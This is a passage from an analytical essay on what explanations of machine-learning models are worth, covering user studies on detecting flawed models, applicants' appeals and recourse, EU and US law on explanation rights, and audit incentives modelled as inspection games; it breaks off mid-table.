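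An honest explanation can also become wrong when the cases change. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single explanation simpler than the model stays faithful to it under every distribution. Suppose an explanation's loss is within 0.02 of the model's on the training data, but 0.40 higher in some rare region. By the paper's formula, shifting 30% of the distribution's weight to that region makes the explanation's loss at least 0.10 higher than the model's. A heat map method that its developers checked only at the old hospital could fail in this way at the new one. If the heat map identified the right model only 70% of the time there, it would be worth 0.04 to the clinician, the same as one observed outcome.

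## Do explanations help people notice a failing model?

The clinician at the new hospital understood her heat map and acted on it every time. Researchers have also tested real people on several different tasks. Some participants had to spot one wrong prediction, such as an inflated price for an apartment. Others had to judge whether a whole model was reliable enough to use. A harder task is diagnosing why a model fails. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (2021), participants had 10 to 20 minutes to search sets of pictures and name up to five things that had changed, such as hats or facial hair.

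In an experiment, explanations can fail to help people notice a broken model for two reasons. The explanations may look the same whether the model is sound or broken, so even an ideal agent would learn nothing from them. Or they may look different but people miss the difference, which is behavioral loss. Researchers have to examine the explanations as well as the people to tell which happened.

### One wrong price

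*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 online participants and hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated New York apartment prices using a simple model that added up weighted features. Everyone who had the model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. Some also saw how the model calculated those prices, for example by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

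The researchers tested people with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the apartment's predicted price. The researchers measured how far people's own estimates differed from this inflated price.

In the first experiment, people who saw the model's workings corrected the predicted price less than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with prices closer to the national average, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared.

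The fourth experiment showed some people a warning, in red, that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These people corrected the model more, and seeing its workings no longer made a significant difference. Without the warning, seeing the workings again made people worse at correcting the price (p < 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment.

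An ideal agent could have ignored the model's workings, so the harm from showing them was entirely behavioral loss. People who saw the weights of a model with only two features were better at predicting its output, but understanding the model in this sense didn't help them notice that it was wrong.

### Defendants younger than the training data

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people on cases unlike those the AI had learned from. In one task, people predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For both, the AI had learned only from defendants above their mid-twenties, so younger defendants were the unfamiliar cases. In a third task, people guessed someone's profession from a biography, and the unfamiliar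 cases were short biographies. Each task had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

Some participants saw static explanations, which colored the features that mattered most. Others could change a feature, such as a defendant's age, and watch the prediction change. People with these interactive explanations were no less likely to agree with wrong predictions than people with static ones. On the two tasks about defendants, however, people found the interactive help more useful.

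People agreed with wrong predictions about release before trial less often when the defendants were young. The same pattern appeared among participants who never saw the AI, whose "agreement" only means that they happened to reach the same answer. The pattern is therefore not evidence that people noticed the model failing on young defendants.

The accuracy figures also show how little there was to gain from noticing the shift:

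| Task | People alone, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Suppose someone who had been following the AI realized that it was worse on unfamiliar cases and used her own judgment for those instead. She would gain 0.9 percentage points on the first task but lose 1.6 and 8.2 points on the other two. Knowing that the AI had become less reliable would be of little use unless she could also tell which of its predictions were wrong.

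The study has two other limits as a test of explanations. None of its groups saw predictions without explanations, so it can't show what the explanations added. The explanations also probably contained little information about the shift, because a list of feature weights doesn't include which ages the training data covered.

### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment much closer to the clinician's situation. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. They were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or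 chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary by Patient Safety Learning, reports that clinicians were 4.4% more accurate with the normal AI and its explanations than when working unaided. When the AI's predictions were systematically biased, clinicians were 11.3% less accurate than when unaided, and the explanations did not reduce the harm.

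The flaw was visible in the explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An ideal agent who saw and understood them would have discounted the predictions, which makes the study the clearest example of behavioral loss in the record.

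Part of the loss may be excusable, though. The explanations were images, so a clinician had to work out that the highlighted patch showed bone and that bone was irrelevant. She also saw only a few cases, and someone who has no reason to doubt a tool may sensibly follow it for a while. The study's main outcome was the accuracy of individual diagnoses, which tests whether clinicians resisted wrong predictions but is weaker evidence about whether they would have stopped relying on the AI after a month of using it.

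Heat maps may add little even when the AI works. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies, 15.7% of the total, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

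### Rating a whole model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells programs that classify animals. For each model, the testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps. They rated whether they would recommend the model for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

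One of the models relied on the background instead of the animal. To examine this flaw outside the user study, the researchers put every bird in a training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting model was right 97% of the time on pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal.

With two of the three heat map methods, testers gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the background model a 2. With the third, both got a 3. Most testers said the heat maps for the background model didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected. These results are the best support here for the critics' claim that explanations can expose a failing model.

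Adebayo and colleagues read the result more cautiously, because the ratings varied widely and some testers still recommended the model. We would also need to know the cost of selling a bad model to calculate how much behavioral loss the hesitation represents, and the ratings have no payoffs attached. Since every tester saw heat maps, we can't tell how people would have rated the models without them.

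The testers rejected other broken models more firmly, including one trained on wrongly labeled pictures and one that had lost some of its training because the researchers reset part of it. They mostly did so because the predictions were visibly wrong, and seldom because of the heat maps. Judging a model by its predictions works for dog breeds, which many people recognize, but a clinician who could see at once that a diagnosis was wrong would have less need of the model.

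In a larger study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told a random group about possible shortcuts and left the others to find out for themselves. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions:

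- SmoothGrad, a heat map method.
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that somebody has named in advance, such as stripes.
- A ranking of the training examples that most influenced the prediction.

The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no hint | Flawed model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Flawed model, hint |
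|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who saw concept scores and got a hint clearly rejected the flawed model. Heat maps helped a little, since people who saw them rated the flawed model one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions and got no hint rated the two equally. But a median of 3 means that a typical participant was undecided about a model that depended on a shortcut.

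### What the explanations contained

Adebayo and colleagues also directly compared explanations of sound and flawed models, which shows how much information the explanations gave people. They used a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

In the 2020 study, researchers trained one model on a picture with the right label and another on the same picture with the wrong label. The two models' heat maps had similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99, depending on the method. Some methods produced nearly the same heat map even after the researchers replaced the upper layers of a network with random numbers. In these cases, a person could see little or no difference between the heat maps, so better training for users or a clearer screen would not have helped much.

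The 2022 study tested a shortcut in X-rays of children's hands. The researchers added a hospital's tag to every film of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a model could predict this age group from the tag alone. They did the same with stripes and with a blurred background, and repeated the tests on X-rays of knees and on pictures of dogs. For each method, they measured how closely the heat map of a tagged picture resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag:

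| Heat map method | Hands, model that uses the tag | Hands, sound model | Dogs, model that uses the tag | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A mark on the tag is useful evidence only if it appears more often, or more strongly, when the model uses the tag. The difference was moderate for the hand X-rays and almost zero for the dogs, where the simplest method marked the tag slightly more strongly for the sound model. The user study was also about dog breeds, so the heat maps may have given participants very little information. At the new hospital, a heat map that also marked the edge of the film for half of all sound models would be worth 0.05 instead of 0.10.

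An explanation of the wrong picture may also reveal nothing, because a heat map can mark the tag only on a film that has one. If 5% of films have a tag and an engineer looks at ten at random, she has a 40% chance of seeing at least one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise people to inspect pictures that contain the suspected shortcut, which assumes that they already suspect it. None of the heat map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, and the concept scores did poorly at detecting it even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

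These results have different causes. The biased diagnoses are mostly behavioral loss, because the flaw was visible, while the wrongly labeled pictures are mostly due to a lack of information. The tags fall somewhere in between, depending on the kind of picture. The user study alone would have shown much the same disappointing result for all three.

### Auditors who know where to look

The same explanation can be more useful to a developer than to a user. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who had time, training and a reason to look for flaws, found one in their own model by reading its weights. They saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the strange apartments to exploit this. Participants who saw the same weights missed the problem, but they were pricing one apartment after another, and nobody had asked them to search for a flaw.

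Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found that knowing about possible shortcuts helped one group of participants reject the flawed model. They did not report separate median ratings for people who had trained models, so the study doesn't show whether that experience made a difference.

A developer who already suspects a shortcut has a simpler test than inspecting explanations. To confirm that their flawed models used the tag, Adebayo and colleagues pasted it onto pictures that each model had assigned to other classes, then counted how often the prediction switched to the class that went with the tag. They counted a model as flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched no more than 10% of the time for each of the three shortcuts. This test takes no interpretation and gives a clearer answer than any of the heat maps.

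Developers most need an explanation to make them suspect a problem in the first place. The participants without a hint needed this too, and most of the explanations gave them too little help. The background model is a partial exception, perhaps because people can easily recognize a highlighted background as wrong without prior suspicion.

These studies with human participants date from 2018 to 2023 and used weighted sums and image classifiers, which participants couldn't question in words. They therefore can't show how much a model's own answers help people find its flaws. Auditors now also search for flaws in language models, which can answer questions about themselves. The Pando experiments and the toxic-text audit both tested such searches, but with AI auditors, so neither shows what a human team would find.

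In nearly all of this work, researchers also planted the flaws, so they knew there was something to find. A hospital that has bought a diagnostic model doesn't know whether it has flaws, and its staff have to divide their attention between looking for them and treating patients.

### Warnings and accuracy reports

The plain-text warning about unusual apartments helped people more than seeing the model's workings did. But it appeared only on the two apartments where the model was badly wrong, so participants never saw a false alarm. An automatic detector would also flag unusual cases that the model handles well, and people might learn to ignore it.

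People seem to respond to automatic warnings. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found that potential users trusted a health prediction less, and were less willing to act on it, when it came with a low confidence score. The study measured trust and willingness to act, and the added caution would improve decisions only if the low scores went to the predictions that were wrong.

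Warnings about unfamiliar inputs also can't catch every failure. A model that relies on a hospital tag was trained on thousands of tagged films, so a new one is a familiar input. An accuracy report for the right group of patients would be more useful in such cases. If the biased AI was wrong mainly about patients over 80, a table of its accuracy by age would have shown this without requiring anyone to interpret an image. None of the experiments compared such a table with an explanation, although it would be an easy condition to add. The table would need known outcomes for enough patients in each group, and it would cover only the groups someone had thought to include.

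## What is an explanation worth to the person being decided about?

A hospital can test a model on past patients whose true condition it knows, but an applicant whom a bank has turned down can't run such a test. She has a letter of refusal and her knowledge of her own life, and she usually sees neither the model nor all the data the bank used. Researchers call her the decision subject, to distinguish her from the person or institution that decides.

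The garbling proof assumes an agent who already has the features and the prediction, so it covers the bank but not the applicant. If her rejection letter also says that her debts are too high for her income, the bank learns nothing, because it calculated the ratio itself. She may learn a lot, partly because she knows things the bank doesn't. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high. If the record is wrong, for example because it is out of date, and the bank tells her the limit, she can find the mistake by calculating the ratio from her own figures and seeing that it is below the limit.

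### Her decision problem

The applicant has at least four choices, and the best one depends on why the bank refused her.

| Choice | When it pays off | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | The refusal is correct and the cause is hard to change | That the other choices would cost more than they return |
| Correct the record | The bank has wrong data about her | Which data the bank used |
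| Appeal | The data are right, but the decision is wrong or unlawful | What the decision depended on |
| Change something and reapply | The refusal is correct and she can change the cause | Which change would lead to approval |

This problem fits within decision theory. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) applies expected utility to explanations in general, and its examples of decisions that explanations can inform include whether to sue a firm.

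Suppose 10% of a bank's refusals are wrong, the time and trouble of an appeal are a loss of 20 to the applicant, and reversing a wrong refusal is a gain of 100. An appeal succeeds exactly when the refusal was wrong. If the bank gives no reasons, an applicant's expected gain from appealing is 0.10 × 100 − 20 = −10, so nobody appeals.

Now suppose the bank gives reasons. Applicants who receive a wrong refusal recognize it 80% of the time, and 5% of those with a correct refusal mistakenly think it is wrong. For every 100 refusals:

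| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Applicants who appeal | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Gain from reversals | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Cost of appealing | 160 | 90 | 250 |
| Net gain | 640 | −90 | 550 |

The reasons are therefore worth 5.5 per refused applicant. If they look wrong to her, the chance that the refusal is wrong is 8 / 12.5, or 64%. That is well above the 20% at which an appeal becomes worthwhile, so she appeals. If they look right, the chance is 2 / 87.5, or about 2%, and she accepts the refusal. An ideal applicant would do the same, so the 5.5 is an information gain in the strict sense. An applicant who knew for certain whether the refusal was wrong would expect to gain 8.

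The value of reasons depends heavily on the cost of appealing. If an appeal cost only 5, everybody would appeal even without being given reasons, and the reasons would be worth about 2.4, mostly because they would save people from hopeless appeals. If an appeal cost more than 64, nobody would appeal even with reasons, so the reasons would be worth nothing for this purpose.

The reasons are also worth less if appeals often fail. If the bank reversed only 60% of the wrong refusals that people appealed, the reasons would be worth 2.3, and below about 31% they would be worth nothing. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists five types of barrier to challenging an algorithmic decision, and not knowing why the decision was made is only one of them. In one of its examples, a platform removes content and gives the time of removal but offers no way to appeal. The paper argues that research and regulation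 concentrate on opacity, although people also need access to evidence, somewhere to bring a challenge, clear standards and effective remedies.

### What the bank's own benchmark records

The bank's decision problem is whether to approve a loan, and the state is whether the applicant will repay. Guo and colleagues' result implies that the reasons add nothing for an ideal loan officer who has the file. A study of real officers might find that the reasons help or distract them, but neither finding would include the applicant's gain of 5.5, because her appeal isn't one of the bank's actions and her gain isn't part of the bank's payoff.

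A researcher could widen the bank's problem to include appeals, but the bank's interests would still differ from the applicant's. Suppose the bank earns 30 on each loan it grants after an appeal and spends 25 on handling each appeal. For every 100 refusals, giving reasons earns the bank 8 × 30 = 240 from extra loans and costs it 12.5 × 25 = 312.5 in extra appeals, a loss of about 0.7 per refused applicant. A bank that judged explanations by its own payoff would leave them out, although the applicants gain far more than the bank loses.

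The framework can measure the applicant's gain if the researcher treats her as the agent, as the appeal example does.

### Changing the outcome next time

Guo and colleagues did consider the applicant in the recourse example from the 2025 version of their paper, noting that the law entitles refused applicants to the principal reasons for the refusal.

Suppose the loan is worth 100 to her. Only one of two changes would get it, paying off a credit card or finding a better-paid job, and she doesn't know which. Each takes effort equivalent to 30, and she can reapply once. Without an explanation, she does best to do both, which leaves her with 40. If the bank names the right one, she does only that and ends up with 70, so the explanation has an information gain of 30.

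This assumes the bank will use the same rule when she reapplies. If the chance of that is 40%, the gain falls to 10. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) says that recommendations are worth less to people if the institution doesn't guarantee them over time. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) suggests that a lender could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a set period.

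A true reason can also be useless as advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies explanations that language models write for refused requests. It calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the features it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant because her income is too low and she has changed jobs too recently. An explanation that mentions only income gives a true reason for the refusal, but a raise alone wouldn't get her the loan, and the 30 she spent on getting one would be wasted. The paper found that for some refusals with several reasons, measures of whether an explanation was correct were little better than chance at predicting whether it offered recourse. The number of those reasons the explanation covered was a better predictor.

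### Showing that this outcome was wrong

An applicant who seeks recourse is trying to get a favourable decision in future. Huang and Grote call this cooperative, because she assumes that the refusal was correct and that the advice she receives reflects how the model works. They call contesting adversarial, because an applicant who tries to have the refusal reversed suspects a mistake that the institution may not want her to find.

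Contesting a decision and learning how to get a better one usually call for different information. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" gives an applicant strong grounds for a complaint but no useful advice. Contesting depends mainly on features that an institution must not use, such as race or age, which people mostly can't change. For this reason, Huang and Grote doubt that one explanation can serve both goals. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* also argues that the two goals need different explanations. Grounds for contesting have to reflect what the model did, while good advice has to reflect how the applicant's circumstances affect each other in the real world.

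Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations could do both, and also help people understand decisions. An institution can generate these explanations without revealing its model's inner workings, and it gives away few trade secrets. An applicant who learns that her income decided the outcome can check that one figure for an error, when otherwise she might have to search thousands of records.

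Huang and Grote's main objection is that a refusal has many true counterfactuals and the institution chooses which to reveal. A firm that rejected someone for a bad personality test could truthfully tell him that more work experience would have got him the job. Their example is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs. To contest a rejection, he would have needed to know that a better test score would have led to an interview. He would also have had to show that his illness caused the low score and had little to do with the work.

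Some discrimination shows up only when several features are changed together. Suppose a candidate is 10 points short of an interview, and the model would give her 6 more points if she were white and 6 more if she were a man. Neither change alone gets her the interview, but both together do. Somebody would have to check seven combinations if there were three forbidden features, and 1,023 if there were ten.

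Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own hypothetical cases to the model, with a case worker to help choose them. The number must be limited because unlimited questions could reveal private data or let somebody reconstruct the model. They admit that this is expensive, and that counterfactuals cost more and are harder to use than they first seem.

### Evidence about this decision

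Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods, even when combined with correct intuitions about how a model should behave, show at most that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's case.

Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that an applicant would have got the loan with £10 more income. If she and someone earning £10 more should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but its mistake could be approving the other person rather than refusing her. An explanation might also show that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. That suggests a flaw in the model, but it doesn't follow that the bank should have approved the loan she asked for.

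In the appeal example, an appeal becomes worthwhile when the chance that the applicant was wrongly refused rises from 10% to 20%. To raise it that far, a suspicious explanation has to be at least 2.25 times as likely after a wrong refusal as after a correct one. The explanation in the example was 16 times as likely. If most models make mistakes near most applicants, as Freiesleben and colleagues believe, evidence of a nearby mistake may be less than 2.25 times as likely after a wrong refusal as after a correct one.

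They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal by the institution's own standards. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank retrains its model 100 times, changing only choices that its data and knowledge do not settle, and 30 of the models approve the applicant. Whatever the correct decision is, at least 30 models get it wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. They conclude that applicants should hear about such disagreement.

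However, the 30% applies to a model picked before anyone knows its answer. The applicant knows that hers refused her, and if refusing is correct, the mistaken models are the 30 that approved her. The disagreement is a good reason to re-examine her case, but it doesn't mean her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong.

A second kind of evidence is an error in the data whose correction would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the information the institution holds about them and try corrected values in the model. Huang and Grote also prefer this for cases like Aisha's. Asking her to confirm her record would catch the error whichever figure it was in, whereas a counterfactual would help her only if it happened to mention the incorrect figure.

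The third is evidence that the model never considered. A student whom a program accuses of cheating might have early drafts and a version history showing that she wrote the essay herself. A human can consider these, but the program has no field for them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on how institutions use algorithms, describes a system that decided whether ill people should get a state-funded caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for a person whose feet had been amputated. A list of the features that drove the decision could have alerted that person to the mistake, but only a human reviewer could have corrected it.

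### Whether reasons help people win appeals

The 80% and 5% in the appeal example are invented, and no experiment seems to have measured the real figures. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) comes closer than most work, because it examines how laypeople evaluate explanations of decisions that affect the person receiving them. In one of its written scenarios, a retired woman asks a bank's chatbot why it refused her a loan. But a person can be satisfied with an explanation that leads her to accept a wrong refusal.

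There are reasons to expect less than 80%. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause iron buildup. The explanation gives him grounds to object only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected. An ideal agent with that knowledge would see the mistake, so his failure to object would be behavioral loss, which a case worker might reduce.

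A researcher could measure this by randomly giving reasons to some refused applicants and not to others, then having experts decide which refusals were wrong. The researcher would compare the number of successful and hopeless appeals per 100 refusals in each group. The share of appeals that succeed could mislead. If two of 100 people refused without reasons appealed and both won, that share would be 100%, compared with 64% in the appeal example, even though four times as many people in that example get a wrong refusal reversed.

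### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, she has the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this meant only a general overview of the system, and that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision.

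The EU Court of Justice took a broader view in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed as a voluntary measure. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

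Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include credit scoring and hiring, even if the decision isn't fully automated. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so its date may not have moved with them.

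American law is older and narrower, but it fits the applicant's problem well. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell her which agency supplied the report and that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. An applicant in Aisha's position could therefore learn the reasons for the refusal and check part of the record behind them.

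How much these rights are worth depends on what happens after a challenge. Wachter and colleagues point out that the GDPR doesn't specify whether a human must decide the case again or the system may be rerun. They say that if a human starts over and ignores the model, the original reasons won't affect the new decision. But in the appeal example, all of the reasons' value comes before that point, when the applicant uses them to decide whether to appeal.

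### Would accuracy or independent review protect her better?

Critics of the right to explanation think individuals are badly placed to police algorithms. Huang and Grote discuss several of these critics, including Grote and Paulo, who argue that laypeople lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use most explanations. Grote and Paulo propose that independent institutions establish whether models are safe, as they do in medicine.

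We can use the appeal example to compare these forms of protection. Each figure below is the average gain for the 100 people the original model refused, and excludes the institution's costs.

| Protection | Gain per person |
|---|---|
| A model that makes half as many wrong refusals, no reasons | 5.0 |
| The original model, with reasons | 5.5 |
| The better model, with reasons | 7.3 |
| A reviewer who rechecks every refusal and reverses 80% of the wrong ones | 8.0 |
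| A model that makes no wrong refusals | 10.0 |

Giving reasons does slightly better than halving the bank's errors, but having a reviewer does better still, because applicants don't have to spend anything on appeals. The critics could also point out that better models make reasons less valuable. Once the bank has halved its errors, adding reasons is worth only 2.3.

However, if each check costs the bank 25, rechecking every refusal costs 25 per refused applicant, compared with about 3 for handling the appeals that reasons prompt. Reasons help because applicants decide which refusals to appeal using knowledge that the bank doesn't have. A reviewer with only the bank's file would be unlikely to catch 80% of the mistakes if many of them were like Aisha's outdated record or Yaojun's illness. A reviewer who asked every applicant for missing information could catch them, but would first have to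 tell applicants what information mattered, which is already part of an explanation.

Even if a model is right about 95% of people, the applicant still needs some way to show that she is one of the other 5%. Huang and Grote object that the critics' alternatives take her agency out of the process. The calculation can account for part of that objection, since she can't act on what she alone knows unless someone gives her a chance to. Huang and Grote leave open how much an institution should have to spend on giving her that chance.

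## Can explanations make developers and users accountable?

The refused applicant can challenge a decision only after the bank has made it. A duty to explain might protect her earlier, if it leads the bank to build a different model.

Someone is accountable when an overseer can demand a justification for their actions and impose consequences. This matters when their interests differ, which economists call a principal-agent problem. A bank (the agent) that wanted exactly what its regulator (the principal) wanted would need advice but not supervision.

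The framework of Guo and colleagues starts from an existing model. In it, an explanation can change how people use the model's predictions, but the model stays the same whether or not anyone has to explain it. The benchmark therefore can't count the value of a company building a better model because it expected to be questioned about it.

### A fine that nobody pays

Suppose a company can build a diagnostic model properly or take a harmful shortcut. The shortcut saves the company 10 and does 50 of harm to patients unless an auditor catches it first, in which case the company pays a fine of 40.

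| Audits | Chance of catching the shortcut | Expected fine | Company's net gain from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 20% | 8 | 2 |
| With explanations | 30% | 12 | −2 |

With explanations in place, the company builds the model properly instead of taking the shortcut, so the audits find nothing. A reviewer of the auditors' files would see that the explanations had never exposed a shortcut and might reasonably propose dropping them, but the company would then go back to the shortcut.

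The explanations are worth 40 here. Without them, the company takes the shortcut and 80% of the harm gets past the auditor, leaving a harm of 40. With them, the company doesn't take the shortcut, so the harm is zero. If it took the shortcut anyway, better detection would reduce the harm only to 35. So 5 of the 40 is the auditor's information gain, assuming she couldn't have worked out the explanation herself, and the other 35 comes from the company's incentive to avoid the shortcut. Once the company has changed its behavior, the measured information gain is zero, because an auditor who is sure that a model is sound learns nothing from an explanation of it.

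The split looks so lopsided because the company sits right at the tipping point. If the shortcut saved it only 7, it would build the model properly even without explanations. If the shortcut saved it 13, it would take it either way. A more realistic case has many companies, whose savings from the shortcut are spread evenly between 0 and 20:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
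| Companies that take the shortcut | 60% | 40% |
| Audits that find a shortcut | 12% | 12% |
| Average harm that gets past the auditors | 24 | 14 |

Explanations now prevent 10 units of harm per company, 3 through better information and 7 through incentives. But the share of audits that find something is the same with and without explanations, because with explanations companies take fewer shortcuts and auditors catch a larger fraction of them. Someone who counted only the problems found would therefore conclude that explanations made no difference.

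### Overseers have incentives too

So far the overseer has audited every company. If audits cost money and keep finding nothing, she has a reason to stop, and companies know this. Game theorists model this problem as an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to check.

Suppose each audit costs 3 and the overseer decides afresh every time. Auditing is worthwhile for her only if at least 20% of companies take the shortcut, since 0.20 × 0.30 × 50 = 3. Companies that would each save 10 avoid the shortcut only if she audits at least five in six of them. In equilibrium, 20% of the companies take the shortcut and she audits exactly five in six.

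Raising the fine from 40 to 80 halves the share of companies she audits, because fewer audits are now enough to deter them, but it doesn't reduce the number of shortcuts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same pattern for an AI system and its auditor, and identifies it as the "paradox of penalties" from the literature on inspection games. The paper also cites Bova and colleagues, who found declining incentives for vigilance in markets for AI auditing.

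A law requiring her to audit slightly more than five in six companies, whatever she had found before, would solve this. No company would take the shortcut, and the audits would cost about 2.5 per company, compared with 10 for audits and undetected harm together when she decides afresh. The commitment is worth more than the explanations appear to be worth in any single year, and that gap makes it hard to defend in a budget meeting.

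Companies won't volunteer explanations either. In the first example, the requirement takes away the company's net gain of 2, while patients gain 40. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers ignore the benefits of accountability and see disclosure mainly as private costs and penalties. This is a reason to be suspicious when a company says trade secrets prevent it from explaining its model, although some of these claims may be legitimate.

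### What a regulator should ask to see

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, work out which explanations help an overseer most. Their regulator oversees a lender whose scoring model is too complex for her to read. She sees only a simple description, a linear regression that shows how the scores rise or fall with a few chosen variables. She first sets the values this description must have, and the lender then builds any model that fits. In equilibrium, the lender follows her wishes for the part of the model that the description covers and its own preferences for the rest.

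The choice of variables therefore matters a great deal. In one of their examples, a company's hiring manager scores applicants with an algorithm. The scores depend on whether applicants have a degree, which half do, and whether they have gaps in their résumés, which fewer do. If both affect the score by about the same amount, a description based on degrees captures more of the variation in scores. But if the manager and the company agree about degrees and disagree about gaps, which are related to gender, only the description based on gaps lets the company fix the problem.

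Blattner and colleagues call the first kind of description agnostic and the second targeted. They prove that when the two sides want the model to predict different things, the best description captures their disagreement. A regulator worried about racial gaps in lending should ask about the variables that best predict who belongs to a minority, even if other variables say more about repayment. Many explanation methods instead try to capture as much of a model's average behavior as possible.

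They also consider banning complex models and allowing only ones the regulator can read in full. Under their assumptions, the ban is better for her only if the disagreement is harder to describe than her ideal model.

They tested these ideas on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each person. The lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. Descriptions used five variables. The gaps below are between majority and minority applicants, in percentage points.

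| Lender's model | Gap in approvals | Gap in average score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
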